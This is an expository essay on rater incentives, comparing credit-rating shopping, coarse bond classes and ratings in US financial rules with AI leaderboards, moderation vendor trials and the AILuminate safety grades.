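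S&P's own behaviour is the more likely explanation for the difference in ratings. Ratings shopping could also have produced some of it, because banks would have hired S&P mainly for deals on which its preliminary view was generous. But banks could have done the same before 2011, when there was no difference.

Comparing letter ratings may understate the effect of commercial interests, which Baghai and Becker suggest an optimist might consider modest at a tenth of a notch. A bank can adjust the size of a tranche until it gets the rating it wants, so under a lower standard it may get the same letter with a smaller cushion instead of a higher letter. S&P had already used its looser method on three fusion deals in early 2011, during the period of perfect agreement.

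On 21 January 2015 the SEC announced its first enforcement actions against a major rating agency. S&P agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million, and another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. It also agreed not to rate fusion deals for a year. According to records kept by NYU Law, the penalty for the 2011 ratings was $35 million, plus $7 million in surrendered earnings and interest, and the penalty over the 2012 criteria was $15 million. S&P used its undisclosed method before it lost its clients, so it can't have been trying to win them back, although the SEC's enforcement director said it had loosened its criteria to obtain business.

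According to the SEC's order on the 2012 criteria, S&P promoted its return with an article claiming that bonds rated under the new criteria could survive economic stress as severe as the Great Depression. The article's original author complained that colleagues had turned it into a "sales pitch" and worried that he might end up in front of the Justice Department or the SEC. S&P retracted the article without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC's case concerned misleading statements, poor records and weak controls, so an agency that openly lowered its standards to attract clients would not have committed the same offence.

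### Many versions of one model

A company can also get the benefit of shopping around while using only one rater, by submitting many versions of its product and publishing the best result. AI developers have been able to do this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a competitor with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). On the leaderboard's scale, a competitor with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The votes measure visitors' preferences rather than safety, but safety ratings are open to the same kind of selection.

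*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models under anonymous names and could choose which one to publish. It identifies 27 versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. It concludes that the leaderboard's organisers had told only some developers about this option.

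To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which they had considered good enough to release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that could keep the better score would have climbed several places in both cases, in the first without changing the model.

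LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly notes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was statistical noise. But a developer that can pick the highest of many scores benefits from that noise.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

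The rule for the best of several ratings can be used to roughly check these figures. A score based on 3,000 evenly divided votes has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. In the researchers' live test, the margins of error were about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about ten, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to produce a gain of 100 points, but it could produce 20, which is more than the gap between the two identical copies.

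LMArena also says that the gain from noise disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. This correction is an advantage over bond ratings, which can stay wrong for years. But it doesn't help a developer's rivals in the first days after a release, when a high position may attract the most attention.

Real differences between versions do not fade with more votes. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that the version visitors like best may not be the best for other purposes. They trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a rival model from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena notes that an AI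 judge rather than human visitors decided the results on the 500 prompts. The experiment is still decent evidence that developers can improve on this kind of test without improving generally, though it doesn't show how many places they would gain on the leaderboard.

Both sides have an interest in the answer, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena's capacity allowed. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. In an earlier reply, it stressed that it published scores only for models that developers released. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a developer could still test dozens of versions and release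 whichever scored highest.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of unreleased versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once. LMArena proposed a milder change. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct for luck in the selection, but a developer that tested exactly ten versions would avoid the label. Publishing all the scores would also show how much the developer had relied on selection.

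### Trying out moderation vendors

The homework company has good reason to try several moderation vendors before buying. Suppose it runs 10,000 old chatbot replies through three of them, and that 100 of the replies are harmful. The results are as follows:

| Vendor | Replies blocked | Harmful replies blocked | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| B | 120 | 80 | 40 |
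| C | 60 | 30 | 30 |

If nobody has labeled the replies, the company sees only the first column, and vendor C looks the least troublesome. With labels, B looks much better. Choosing B over A lets through ten more harmful replies but avoids 170 wrong blocks, which may be a reasonable trade. Choosing C over B lets through another 50 harmful replies and avoids only ten more wrong blocks.

The company is choosing well if it labels the replies, decides in advance what share of the harmful ones a filter must catch, and then picks the vendor that meets that standard and blocks the fewest harmless ones. If a vendor returns scores, the company should also try other cut-offs, because C may have a good classifier with a lenient default. If the company picks C just because C blocks the fewest replies, it is shopping for a lenient rater, and its users are like investors who rely on a rating without knowing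 how the issuer chose the agency.

Even a careful buyer should expect the vendor that scores best in a trial to do worse in use. If three vendors each miss 20% of harmful replies, and the buyer tests each on a separate set of 100 harmful replies, the best of them will appear to miss about 17% on average. The buyer can correct for this by testing its chosen vendor again on new replies, much as LMArena planned to wait for new votes.

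Even if the company chooses B for good reasons, its advertising can still mislead. It might tell a school that an independent vendor had graded nearly 99% of its replies as safe, without mentioning that A had blocked more than twice as many replies as B had. The company could avoid this by naming all the vendors it had tried and giving their error rates on the same labelled replies.

Shopping for a lenient rater is easier with AI moderation services than it was with simple bonds. The services disagree widely about the same texts, so a deployer that tries several can expect to find a lenient one. Trials are also cheap, and the deployer can keep the results private.

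Catering is also possible, because a moderation vendor that keeps losing trials for blocking too much has the same reason to loosen its grades as S&P had in 2012. There is no public evidence that any vendor has done this, and a vendor may block less because it has fixed false positives. But if a vendor loosened its classifier to win new customers, existing customers could also get a looser filter they never asked for.

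## What coarse grades hide: insurers' bond classes and the AILuminate grades

A vendor could loosen its classifier slightly and still return the same grade for most texts, because each grade covers a range of risk. That range is a problem even when every grade is accurate, because a deployer that sees only the grade has to treat all replies with that grade alike.

### What a wide grade costs

Suppose the homework company assigns a loss of 1 to blocking a harmless reply and a loss of 9 to showing a harmful one. If a reply has a chance *p* of being harmful, the average loss is 9*p* from showing it and 1 − *p* from blocking it. These are equal when *p* is 10%, so the company should block any reply that is more than 10% likely to be harmful.

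The vendor returns only the grade "low", which in this example covers chances spread evenly from 2% to 30%. The average is 16%.

| What the company does with replies graded "low" | Average cost per reply |
|---|---|
| Shows them all | 9 × 0.16 = 1.44 |
| Blocks them all | 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 |
| Sees the exact chance, and blocks only those above 10% | 0.73 |

The last figure, 0.73, is a weighted average over two groups of replies. Two sevenths of the replies have a chance below 10%, averaging 6%, so showing them gives an expected loss of 0.54 each. The other five sevenths average 20%, so blocking them gives an expected loss of 0.80 each.

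If the company doesn't know the exact chance, its best choice is to block every reply in the grade, which means losing an extra 0.11 per reply. Out of every 10,000 replies graded "low", it blocks about 2,900 that were safe enough to show.

Adding grades helps only if the cut-offs fall in useful places. Splitting "low" at 16% would reduce the cost to 0.79, achieving less than half of the possible saving. Splitting it at 10% would achieve all of it for this company, but none for a deployer that puts the cost of showing a harmful reply at 4 instead of 9. That deployer should block replies above 20%, and on average it would do no better with the split than by showing everything.

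Exact scores can be worse than a coarse grade if they are wrong. If the vendor reported half the true chance, the company would block at a reported 10% and let through replies with a true chance of up to 20%. Its average cost would be 0.90, which is more than if it ignored the scores and blocked the whole grade. Errors of this size are realistic, given how poorly calibrated Faulkner and colleagues' small checkers were. A score of 0.137 also looks more precise than a grade of "low", even when the score is wrong.

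Coarse grades are also easier to use. A school can write "nothing above low" into a contract, and its staff can remember what the rule means.

### Why raters may prefer a few grades

A rater may also gain from withholding detail. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier without competitors can earn the most by revealing very little. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and only the sellers know which are good. The certifier charges just under $50 and tells buyers only that the seller has paid. If buyers assume that anything uncertified is worthless, every seller pays, and buyers pay $50, the average value, for a certified product. If the certifier published exact values instead, its best fee would be $25. Only sellers of the better half of products would pay it, so the certifier's income per seller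 would fall to $12.50.

In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can restore the information that a single certifier withholds. That withholding result also depends on buyers distrusting anything uncertified, and most companies choosing an AI model don't distrust it for lacking a safety grade.

Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, explain coarse credit ratings as a result of conflicting interests. In their model, the rating agency cares about both issuers and investors. It wants to inflate ratings somewhat, but it would rather give an unbiased rating than a grossly inflated one. A simple model of this type shows why wide grades can then be more believable than exact scores. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and the agency wants investors to think each issuer is 5 points better than it is. If the agency published exact scores, it would add 5 to each,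 investors would subtract 5, and it would then have to add more.

Two grades avoid this problem. If the lower grade covers 0 to 40 and the upper one 40 to 100, investors assume average qualities of 20 and 70. The agency wants investors to think a company of quality 30 is a 35. The upper grade would make them think it is a 70, which is a bigger exaggeration than the agency wants, so it honestly gives the lower grade. A believable scale can have at most three grades if the agency's bias is 5 points, and at most seven if the bias is 1 point.

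On this account, the coarse scale limits inflation, and a regulator that simply orders a finer one may get less honest ratings. Goel and Thakor also find that competition can make ratings coarser, the opposite of its effect in Lizzeri's model. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor argue in *Can information imprecision be valuable?* that coarse ratings can be best for society even if more precise ones would cost nothing. None of these theories is about moderation vendors, whose four-step scales may just be convenient.

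### Insurers and the six classes

A coarse grade does more harm when someone can choose among the things that share it. An insurer can choose which bonds to buy within a class, while a deployer has to deal with whatever replies its chatbot writes.

American insurers must hold capital, money that can absorb losses, against the bonds they own. State regulators coordinate these rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which for many years sorted bonds into six classes by credit rating. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek 2026) explains that every bond from AAA to A- required the same amount of capital. For each $100 invested, an insurer needed $0.30 of capital in that top class, $0.96 for bonds rated BBB and $16.96 for those rated CCC. An insurer could therefore move $100 million from AAA bonds to A- bonds without holding more capital, and would usually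 earn more interest. Moving the money one notch further, to BBB+, required another $660,000 of capital.

Becker and Ivashina (2015), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, tested whether insurers took advantage of this by comparing their bonds with those of mutual funds and pension funds, which don't face the same capital rules. Insurers preferred the safer classes overall, as regulators intended, but within a class they preferred bonds with higher yields. In the 2012 working paper, they report that before the financial crisis insurers held 63% of the lowest-yielding investment-grade bonds and 86% of the highest-yielding, counting only bonds held by the three kinds of investor.

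Bonds can also have higher yields because they are hard to sell, and such bonds would suit insurers, who hold bonds for years. But the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for this, and it also appeared when they measured risk by the price of insurance against default. Insurers also didn't seem to be choosing underpriced bonds, since the ones they favoured earned no better returns than others and were more volatile. Within the top class, the quarter of bonds that cost the most to insure did turn out to be riskier, with a 6% chance of dropping to a lower class within three months, compared with 1% for the quarter that cost the least.

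The six wide classes gave insurers an opportunity to seek high yields, but insurers' circumstances affected how much they used it. Although the classes stayed the same, the preference for high yields disappeared in the second half of 2007 and returned in the second half of 2009. It was stronger among insurers with little capital to spare and, among listed companies, weaker in those with better corporate governance.

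Insurers that had taken more of this risk lost more of their stock market value in 2008. Riskier investment-grade companies also issued more bonds when insurers were most eager for yield, which suggests that a coarse scale can affect what borrowers supply as well as what investors buy.

Insurers did something similar with collateralised loan obligations, which divide pools of corporate loans into tranches. According to *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022), their holdings grew almost ninefold in the decade to 2019, reaching $125 billion, and they preferred tranches rated Aa, A or Baa to those rated Aaa. (These are Moody's names for AA, A, BBB and AAA.) The paper also attributes this preference to the coarse capital rules. That explanation works for Aa and A, which shared a class with Aaa, but not for Baa, which carried a higher capital charge.

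After nearly a decade of work, the NAIC replaced the six classes with a scale of twenty steps, and the new charges took effect at the end of 2021. An A- bond now requires more capital than a AAA bond. But Becker and Ivashina found that insurers preferred higher yields even among bonds with the same letter rating, so a finer scale can't remove the problem completely. It also makes more rating differences worth money. An insurer now gains capital relief if an agency rates an A- bond AAA, which it didn't under the old rules. Drexler and Polacek found that the insurers hit hardest by the change turned more to privately rated bonds.

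### AILuminate's five grades

A company choosing an AI model can be in the same position as an insurer choosing a bond. If a school accepts any chatbot built on a model graded "good", a company selling the school a homework chatbot has no reason to pay more for the safest model in that grade, and may prefer one that refuses fewer requests.

MLCommons, a non-profit association that grew out of a project to test computing speed, issues grades of this kind through its AILuminate benchmark. The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as hate, self-harm and violent crime. A group of AI models then judges whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set the following cut-offs:

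| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses the worse of their scores as the reference rate. At least two small open models therefore always get "good" or better, and the standard should rise as such models improve.

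If the reference rate is 2%, "good" covers everything between 1% and 3%. Models with 121 and 350 violations in 12,000 replies would both be "good", but one with 119 would be "very good". The overall grade can also hide a weakness in one hazard. A model that failed 60 of the 1,000 self-harm prompts and no others would have an overall rate of 0.5% and be "very good". MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, and a company building a chatbot for teenagers should look at those grades first.

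Because the grades are relative, they can also sound better than the results. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a report on an anonymous system from a Chinese-language trial, gives the cut-offs as percentages. A system could break the rules in up to 29.8% of its replies to prompts about weapons of mass destruction and still be graded "very good" on that hazard. For nine of the twelve hazards, no system could be graded "poor", because that required a rate above three times the reference rate, which was more than 100%. This was an unfinished version, and the judging models tend to flag too many replies, so the true rates were probably lower. Even so, a buyer who saw only "very good" would probably not expect a cut-off near 30%.

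MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems tested in English, all from 2024. Four were "very good", including two of Anthropic's Claude models, and eight were "good", including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two were "fair", one was "poor" and none was "excellent". In the Chinese trial, MLCommons graded three systems "very good", ten "good" and two "fair". Google's small Gemma 2 model was "very good" in English but only "good" on the MLCommons page for French. The grades alone don't show whether it behaved worse in French or the reference models behaved better.

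The version numbers are confusing. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) covers the release of version 1.1, but in mid-2026 MLCommons's main benchmark page still described the safety test as version 1.0. The page also listed a draft version 0.5 of a separate test of jailbreak resistance.

### Errors in the grades

Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error for a result can span several grades. They designed the judging models to let few unsafe replies through, so these models wrongly flag many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this bias matters less than it might because it also affects the reference models.

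The bias doesn't cancel out, however, because wrongly flagging safe replies pushes the grades towards the middle. Suppose the judges flag every unsafe reply and also 1% of the safe ones. A reference model with a true violation rate of 1% would score about 2%, and a better model with a true rate of 0.4% would score about 1.4%. The better model has 0.4 times as many violations and should get "very good", but its measured ratio is 0.7, so it gets "good". A model with a true rate of 4% would score about 5% and get "fair" instead of "poor". No model could get "excellent", since even a perfect one would score 1%.

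Publishing each model's measured rate with its margin of error would let a buyer see whether two neighbouring grades reflect a real difference. This would be more useful than a finer scale, which would not fix errors like these.

### Who funds and governs the benchmark

MLCommons relies on sponsors and offered to include their systems in the first public results. Sponsorship could therefore secure a place in the table, but nothing suggests that it improved a system's grade. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many universities among the organisations whose staff have taken part in the working group behind the benchmark. MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, gives Google as his affiliation in the AILuminate paper. The benchmark's partner, the AI Verify Foundation, belongs to a Singaporean government agency.

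MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* answers the concern about conflicts of interest by citing the legal duties of the association's directors, its open process and its use of several outside firms to write prompts. MLCommons sees "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. Having competitors in the same working group probably makes it harder to favour any one of them. This arrangement offers less protection against standards that are too easy for all of them, and the members share an interest in a scale that rates most leading models "good".

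Developers can also keep their models out of the table. MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met its criteria but whose makers prohibited testing or asked it to omit the results. This is better disclosure than in the mortgage market, where investors couldn't see which ratings a bank had rejected. In Lizzeri's model, buyers would assume the worst about these models, but real buyers may never look at the list.

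### Aiming just past a cut-off

A developer can learn its likely grade before it takes the official test. MLCommons offers an online practice test that uses the same judging models and about half of the benchmark's prompts, and calls it a "very close approximation" of the official one. Developers are not allowed to publish practice results under the MLCommons name, but they can keep adjusting a model until it passes. In 2026 MLCommons announced an assurance programme that includes both practice testing "to guide iterative model tuning" and a risk label based on the benchmark (MLCommons, 2026).

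Some of this tuning makes models safer. Mistral's large model was graded "fair" on its own and "good" with a filter on its output. But with a reference rate of 2%, a developer with a 1.1% violation rate needs only a small improvement to reach "very good", while one at 2.8% could halve its violations and still be "good". A developer at 0.5% could let its rate nearly double, perhaps to make the model refuse less, and stay "very good". Insurers similarly took on more risk within the same bond class when they bought A- bonds.

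Luck can also improve a model's grade. If the cut-off is 1%, a model with a true rate of 1.05% would fall below it in about three out of ten official tests, so a developer could benefit from testing repeatedly, as on Chatbot Arena. Ghosh and colleagues considered a tight limit on the number of evaluations per developer, but they list it as not adopted.

MLCommons' rules against gaming discourage methods that raise the score without making the system correspondingly safer, such as training a model to refuse any question on the tested topics. An advertised system must have the same safety features as the tested one, and developers that break the rules risk a permanent ban. But a developer can still follow the rules by making real safety improvements and stopping once the system reaches the cut-off for a grade.

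There is no public evidence that developers aim for the cut-offs. If they did, many models would have rates just below half the reference rate and few would have rates just above it. Fifteen grades are far too few to reveal such a pattern, but MLCommons, which reports that 109 models have been tested across its benchmarks, could look for it in the underlying scores.

A model can get a good grade more easily by refusing too much, because AILuminate doesn't measure whether replies are useful. MLCommons concedes that a model could pass by producing nothing useful, though it considers this unlikely. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a competing index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refused everything would lose points.

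The index is a number, so a developer gets some credit for every improvement, whatever its starting score. But buyers may read too much into a difference of a point or two, and a school that required a score of at least 80 would give developers a new cut-off to aim for.

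## Credit ratings written into United States financial rules

United States regulators began writing credit ratings into financial rules in 1936. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove them, but many remain. Thousands of banks and insurers choose their investments with the cut-offs in these rules in mind, which makes a cut-off much harder to remove than a safety score required by a school, which the school can drop at any time.

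### From rating manuals to an official list

In February 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds and told them to use "recognized rating manuals" to identify such bonds. In practice, banks could no longer buy bonds that the rating agencies rated below BBB. Insurance regulators and then pension regulators introduced similar rules over the following decades, according to the Mercatus Center.

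In 1975 the SEC made brokers' capital requirements depend on the ratings of the bonds they held. It worried that a sham agency might sell AAA ratings to anyone who paid, so it drew up a list of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the list. The SEC published no criteria for joining it and added only four firms in the next 25 years. By the end of 2000, mergers had reduced the list to the original three. A 2006 law specified criteria, and by the end of 2008 the list had ten members.

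These rules made high ratings worth money. Before the financial crisis, a bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of mortgages, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of mortgage securities rated AA or better. A rule change alone could also move prices. When the ban on speculative bonds was extended to savings institutions in 1989, they had to sell large holdings and the market for those bonds slumped, although the ban contained no new information about the borrowers.

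### The regulatory licence

Partnoy (1999) argues in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* that these rules gave rating agencies a second product to sell, which he calls a "regulatory license". He explains it with an imaginary company that grades meat. At first, people pay for its grades only because they are accurate, so the company would lose customers if it approved meat padded with fat and filler. Then the government rules that people may buy only Grade A meat and allows only a few approved companies to award the grade. Sellers now need a Grade A seal whether or not anyone believes it. The company can approve padded meat as long as it keeps the government's approval, and it can charge more because unapproved competitors can't offer the seal.

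Bond issuers can be in the same position as the meat sellers. Suppose an accurate rating saves an issuer $50,000 by informing investors, and any rating that lets banks buy the bond saves it another $400,000. If investors stop believing the rating, the issuer will still pay up to $400,000 for it.

Some buyers paid for the legal benefit of a rating. Banks needed less capital for a security if an AAA-rated insurer had guaranteed it, and the insurance group AIG had that rating. In its 2007 accounts, quoted by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (2016), AIG reported that it had sold banks and other institutions $379 billion of default protection to provide "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation".

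Partnoy goes further and argues that ratings are valuable because of these legal benefits rather than the information they contain. This is too strong, since companies with lower S&P ratings have defaulted much more often. He replies that agencies keep their records accurate largely by downgrading borrowers after bad news is already public. One-year default rates can't rule out that explanation, because an agency could downgrade a failing company just before the year over which defaults are counted.

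Coffee raises a better objection, pointing out that the agencies' failures were largely limited to structured products such as mortgage securities and CDOs. Corporate bond ratings also had legal force, but they performed much better. Legal force therefore can't fully explain why ratings failed, unless it does more damage in some markets than in others.

### How a legal benefit can stop a rater gathering information

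*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) shows how the damage from writing ratings into regulation can vary. In its model, an agency decides how much information to gather about the companies it rates, and investors understand what the agency is doing. Regulation makes highly rated bonds more valuable to the institutions that hold them.

In a simplified version, 100 companies each need to borrow $100. Half have good projects, and their bonds are worth $103 to investors. The other half have bad projects, and their bonds are worth $95. The average is $99, so without ratings nobody will lend. An agency can find out which projects are good by spending $0.50 on each company. If it gives a high rating only to the companies with good projects, it can charge each of them $3, the difference between the bond's value and the loan. It takes in $150, spends $50 and makes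 a profit of $100.

If a rule makes every highly rated bond worth more to banks, the agency can raise its fee by that added value. It can also save the cost of inspection by giving all 100 companies a high rating.

| Legal benefit per bond | Profit if the agency inspects and rates only good companies highly | Profit if it rates every company highly without inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $0, because nobody buys the bonds |
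| $2 | $200 | $100 |
| $4 | $300 | $300 |
| $5 | $350 | $400 |

Once the benefit exceeds $4, the agency makes more money by gathering no information. Investors know that a high rating now carries no information about a company, but they buy the bonds for the legal benefit. Educating investors would not help here, as it would in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, where investors take ratings at face value.

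The legal benefit at which the agency stops inspecting depends on what it is rating. If inspection cost $1 per company instead of $0.50, the agency would stop when the benefit reached $3. A benefit of $3.50 would then ruin the ratings of complex securities, which cost more to inspect, but not those of simple bonds. This fits Coffee's observation.

Below the tipping point, a legal benefit always increases the number of high ratings, but it can make ratings either more or less informative, depending partly on how many of the companies are good. Suppose a quick inspection is right 80% of the time and a careful one 90%. If 70 of the 100 companies are good, the quick inspection produces 62 high ratings and the careful one 66, so a reward for high ratings encourages careful inspection. If only 30 are good, the quick inspection produces 38 and the careful one 34, so the same reward encourages quick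 inspection. Removing ratings from the rules could therefore make some ratings less accurate.

### What official recognition was worth

The legal benefit of a high rating is hard to measure because the rating usually also gives investors information about the borrower. In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan separated these effects by studying a change in one agency's legal status. The Canadian agency Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) already rated some companies with bonds in the American market, but its ratings didn't count under American rules until the SEC added it to the official list in February 2003. Investors could read its ratings both before and after that date.

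After DBRS gained recognition, bond yields moved in the direction its ratings implied. A DBRS rating one notch better than a company's other ratings was associated with a 0.39 percentage point fall in borrowing costs, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. The effect was larger near the bottom of investment grade, where an additional favourable rating was most likely to change which bonds regulated investors could hold.

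The effect was larger near investment grade, which is good evidence that investors were paying for the legal benefit. Recognition may also have made investors trust DBRS more, but greater trust should have affected bonds throughout the scale. The study estimates the value of the legal benefit for one agency at one moment. It doesn't show that DBRS loosened its standards once its ratings were worth more.

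### Removing ratings from the rules after 2010

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) reports that bank regulators had made the most progress. Before buying a bond, a bank must now establish that the risk of default is low, and it must do more research if the bond is complex or the investment is large. It may consult a rating, but it must also consider other evidence and make the final decision itself. The regulator of credit unions gave similar guidance.

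The SEC also changed its rule for money market funds, which hold short-term debt and are used by many investors like bank accounts. The old rule required 97% of a fund's securities to have ratings in the top short-term category. The new rule requires the fund's board to decide whether each security "presents minimal credit risks", based on factors such as the issuer's finances and its ability to repay in a crisis. Funds must still disclose ratings in some circumstances.

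Many other references to credit ratings remained. In 2017, federal law still required investment-grade ratings for certain government loans to highway and water projects, and laws on railway loans, rural electricity bonds and pension insurance also used ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act had not changed these laws. In 2016, the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule with a cut-off at BBB-. States, cities and universities continued to write minimum ratings into their own investment policies, which no federal agency had the power to change.

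Insurers' capital rules are probably the most important rules that still depend on credit ratings. They are state rules, so section 939A doesn't apply to them. Under the NAIC's twenty-step scale, insurers get capital relief even for private letter ratings.

### Insurers' mortgage securities without ratings

The NAIC had already stopped using ratings for insurers' mortgage securities. By 2009 the agencies had downgraded so many of these securities that the existing rules would have required insurers to hold about four times as much capital against them as in 2008. The NAIC instead paid two investment firms to estimate the losses on each security. From the end of 2009 PIMCO covered securities backed by home loans, and from the end of 2010 BlackRock covered those backed by commercial property.

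The NAIC also changed how it calculated the capital requirement. Suppose an insurer holds a security with a face value of $100, and PIMCO expects $12 of that to be lost. If the insurer values the security at $90 in its accounts, it has already recognized $10 of the loss and needs roughly $2 of capital to cover the rest. If it values the security at $88, it needs almost none. The actual rule sorts the results into six classes, with a small capital charge even for the safest.

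This formula covers the losses that the NAIC's advisers expect, but capital is supposed to protect an insurer when losses are worse than expected. Ignoring interest, a security that has a 95% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing is worth $95. An insurer that values it at $95 needs almost no capital, yet has a 5% chance of losing all $95. Owning many such securities doesn't solve the problem, because a property crash could make them fail together.

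Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculate that insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities in 2012, when the old rules would have required $19.36 billion. Insurers also bought riskier securities after the change. The investment-grade share, by value, of the newly issued commercial mortgage securities they bought fell from 92.5% in the two years before the change to 47.0% in the two years after. For corporate bonds, whose rules had not changed, the share fell only from 91.3% to 89.1%.

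However, new purchases were only a small part of what insurers owned. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, followed insurers' holdings until 2015 and found that the main effect was on the securities they already had. Insurers usually sell bonds that fall below investment grade, partly because the capital charge rises, but they became much less likely to sell downgraded mortgage securities. The share of their mortgage securities rated below investment grade averaged 2.6% from 2005 to 2008. Downgrades raised it to 22% in 2009, and by 2015 it was 34%. The share for their other bonds stayed at about 5%. By 2015 mortgage securities made up about 8% of insurers' bond holdings but 40% of their holdings below investment grade.

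Becker and colleagues used the new formula to test whether capital charges were the cause. They compared securities just above and just below the cut-offs between the six classes. These securities carried similar risk but different charges, and life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell those with the higher charge.

Most of the capital relief came from the formula, not from the decision to drop ratings. The regulator had hired raters with no reason to please the insurers, but its formula required too little capital at any given level of risk. Becker and Opp found that the new loss estimates were useful but predicted defaults no better than ratings did. They also looked for signs that PIMCO and BlackRock, which trade bonds themselves, had used their new role to benefit their own trading, and found none.

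It may have had good reasons to do so in 2009. Insurers were short of capital, and if they had all sold their downgraded securities at once, prices would have fallen further. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2021) found that the change made insurers less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities or seek outside financing. But it also let them buy more low-rated mortgage securities while holding much less capital against them. Preventing forced sales didn't require lowering capital requirements for new purchases or making the change permanent.

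Lobbying is another possible explanation, because large life insurers gained the most. Becker and Opp suggest a more innocent one, which is that regulators depend on the industry to check technical rules, and insurers are quick to point out mistakes that cost them money but have no reason to mention those that save them money.

### What else a rule could use

Partnoy would replace ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand on a bond compared with a safe government bond. Market prices react to bad news faster than agencies do, and issuers cannot choose who prices their bonds as they can choose a lenient agency. The Mercatus Center would instead let each bank or insurer choose its own advisers and require it to justify its investments to its regulator.

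Coffee doubts that either approach would be enough. Market measures of credit risk are volatile, and for many structured products they don't exist. Most institutions can't analyse such products themselves, and some would take too much risk to earn more than their competitors. If regulators simply dropped ratings, an institution could rely on almost any adviser it liked. Coffee sees the issuer-pays arrangement as the deeper problem and would rather change how issuers choose and pay agencies.

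The insurers' experience supports him in that a substitute can be worse than the ratings it replaces, but it is weaker support for giving ratings automatic legal force. The bank rules take a middle course, in which a rating counts as evidence but can't settle the question by itself. This makes more work for supervisors, who have to read a bank's reasons instead of looking up a letter grade. It also addresses Coffee's concern that investors use ratings as legal cover for bad decisions.

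### Legal cover for using a moderation grade

A deployer could want the same kind of cover from a moderation vendor. One test is whether the deployer would keep paying if the vendor's grades were random, because that would mean it is paying for something other than information.

No known American rule does for moderation grades what the 1936 rule did for bond ratings, although some proposed AI laws would give legal weight to outside assessments. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. That protection doesn't depend on a vendor's grade, so it gives the homework company no extra reason to buy one.

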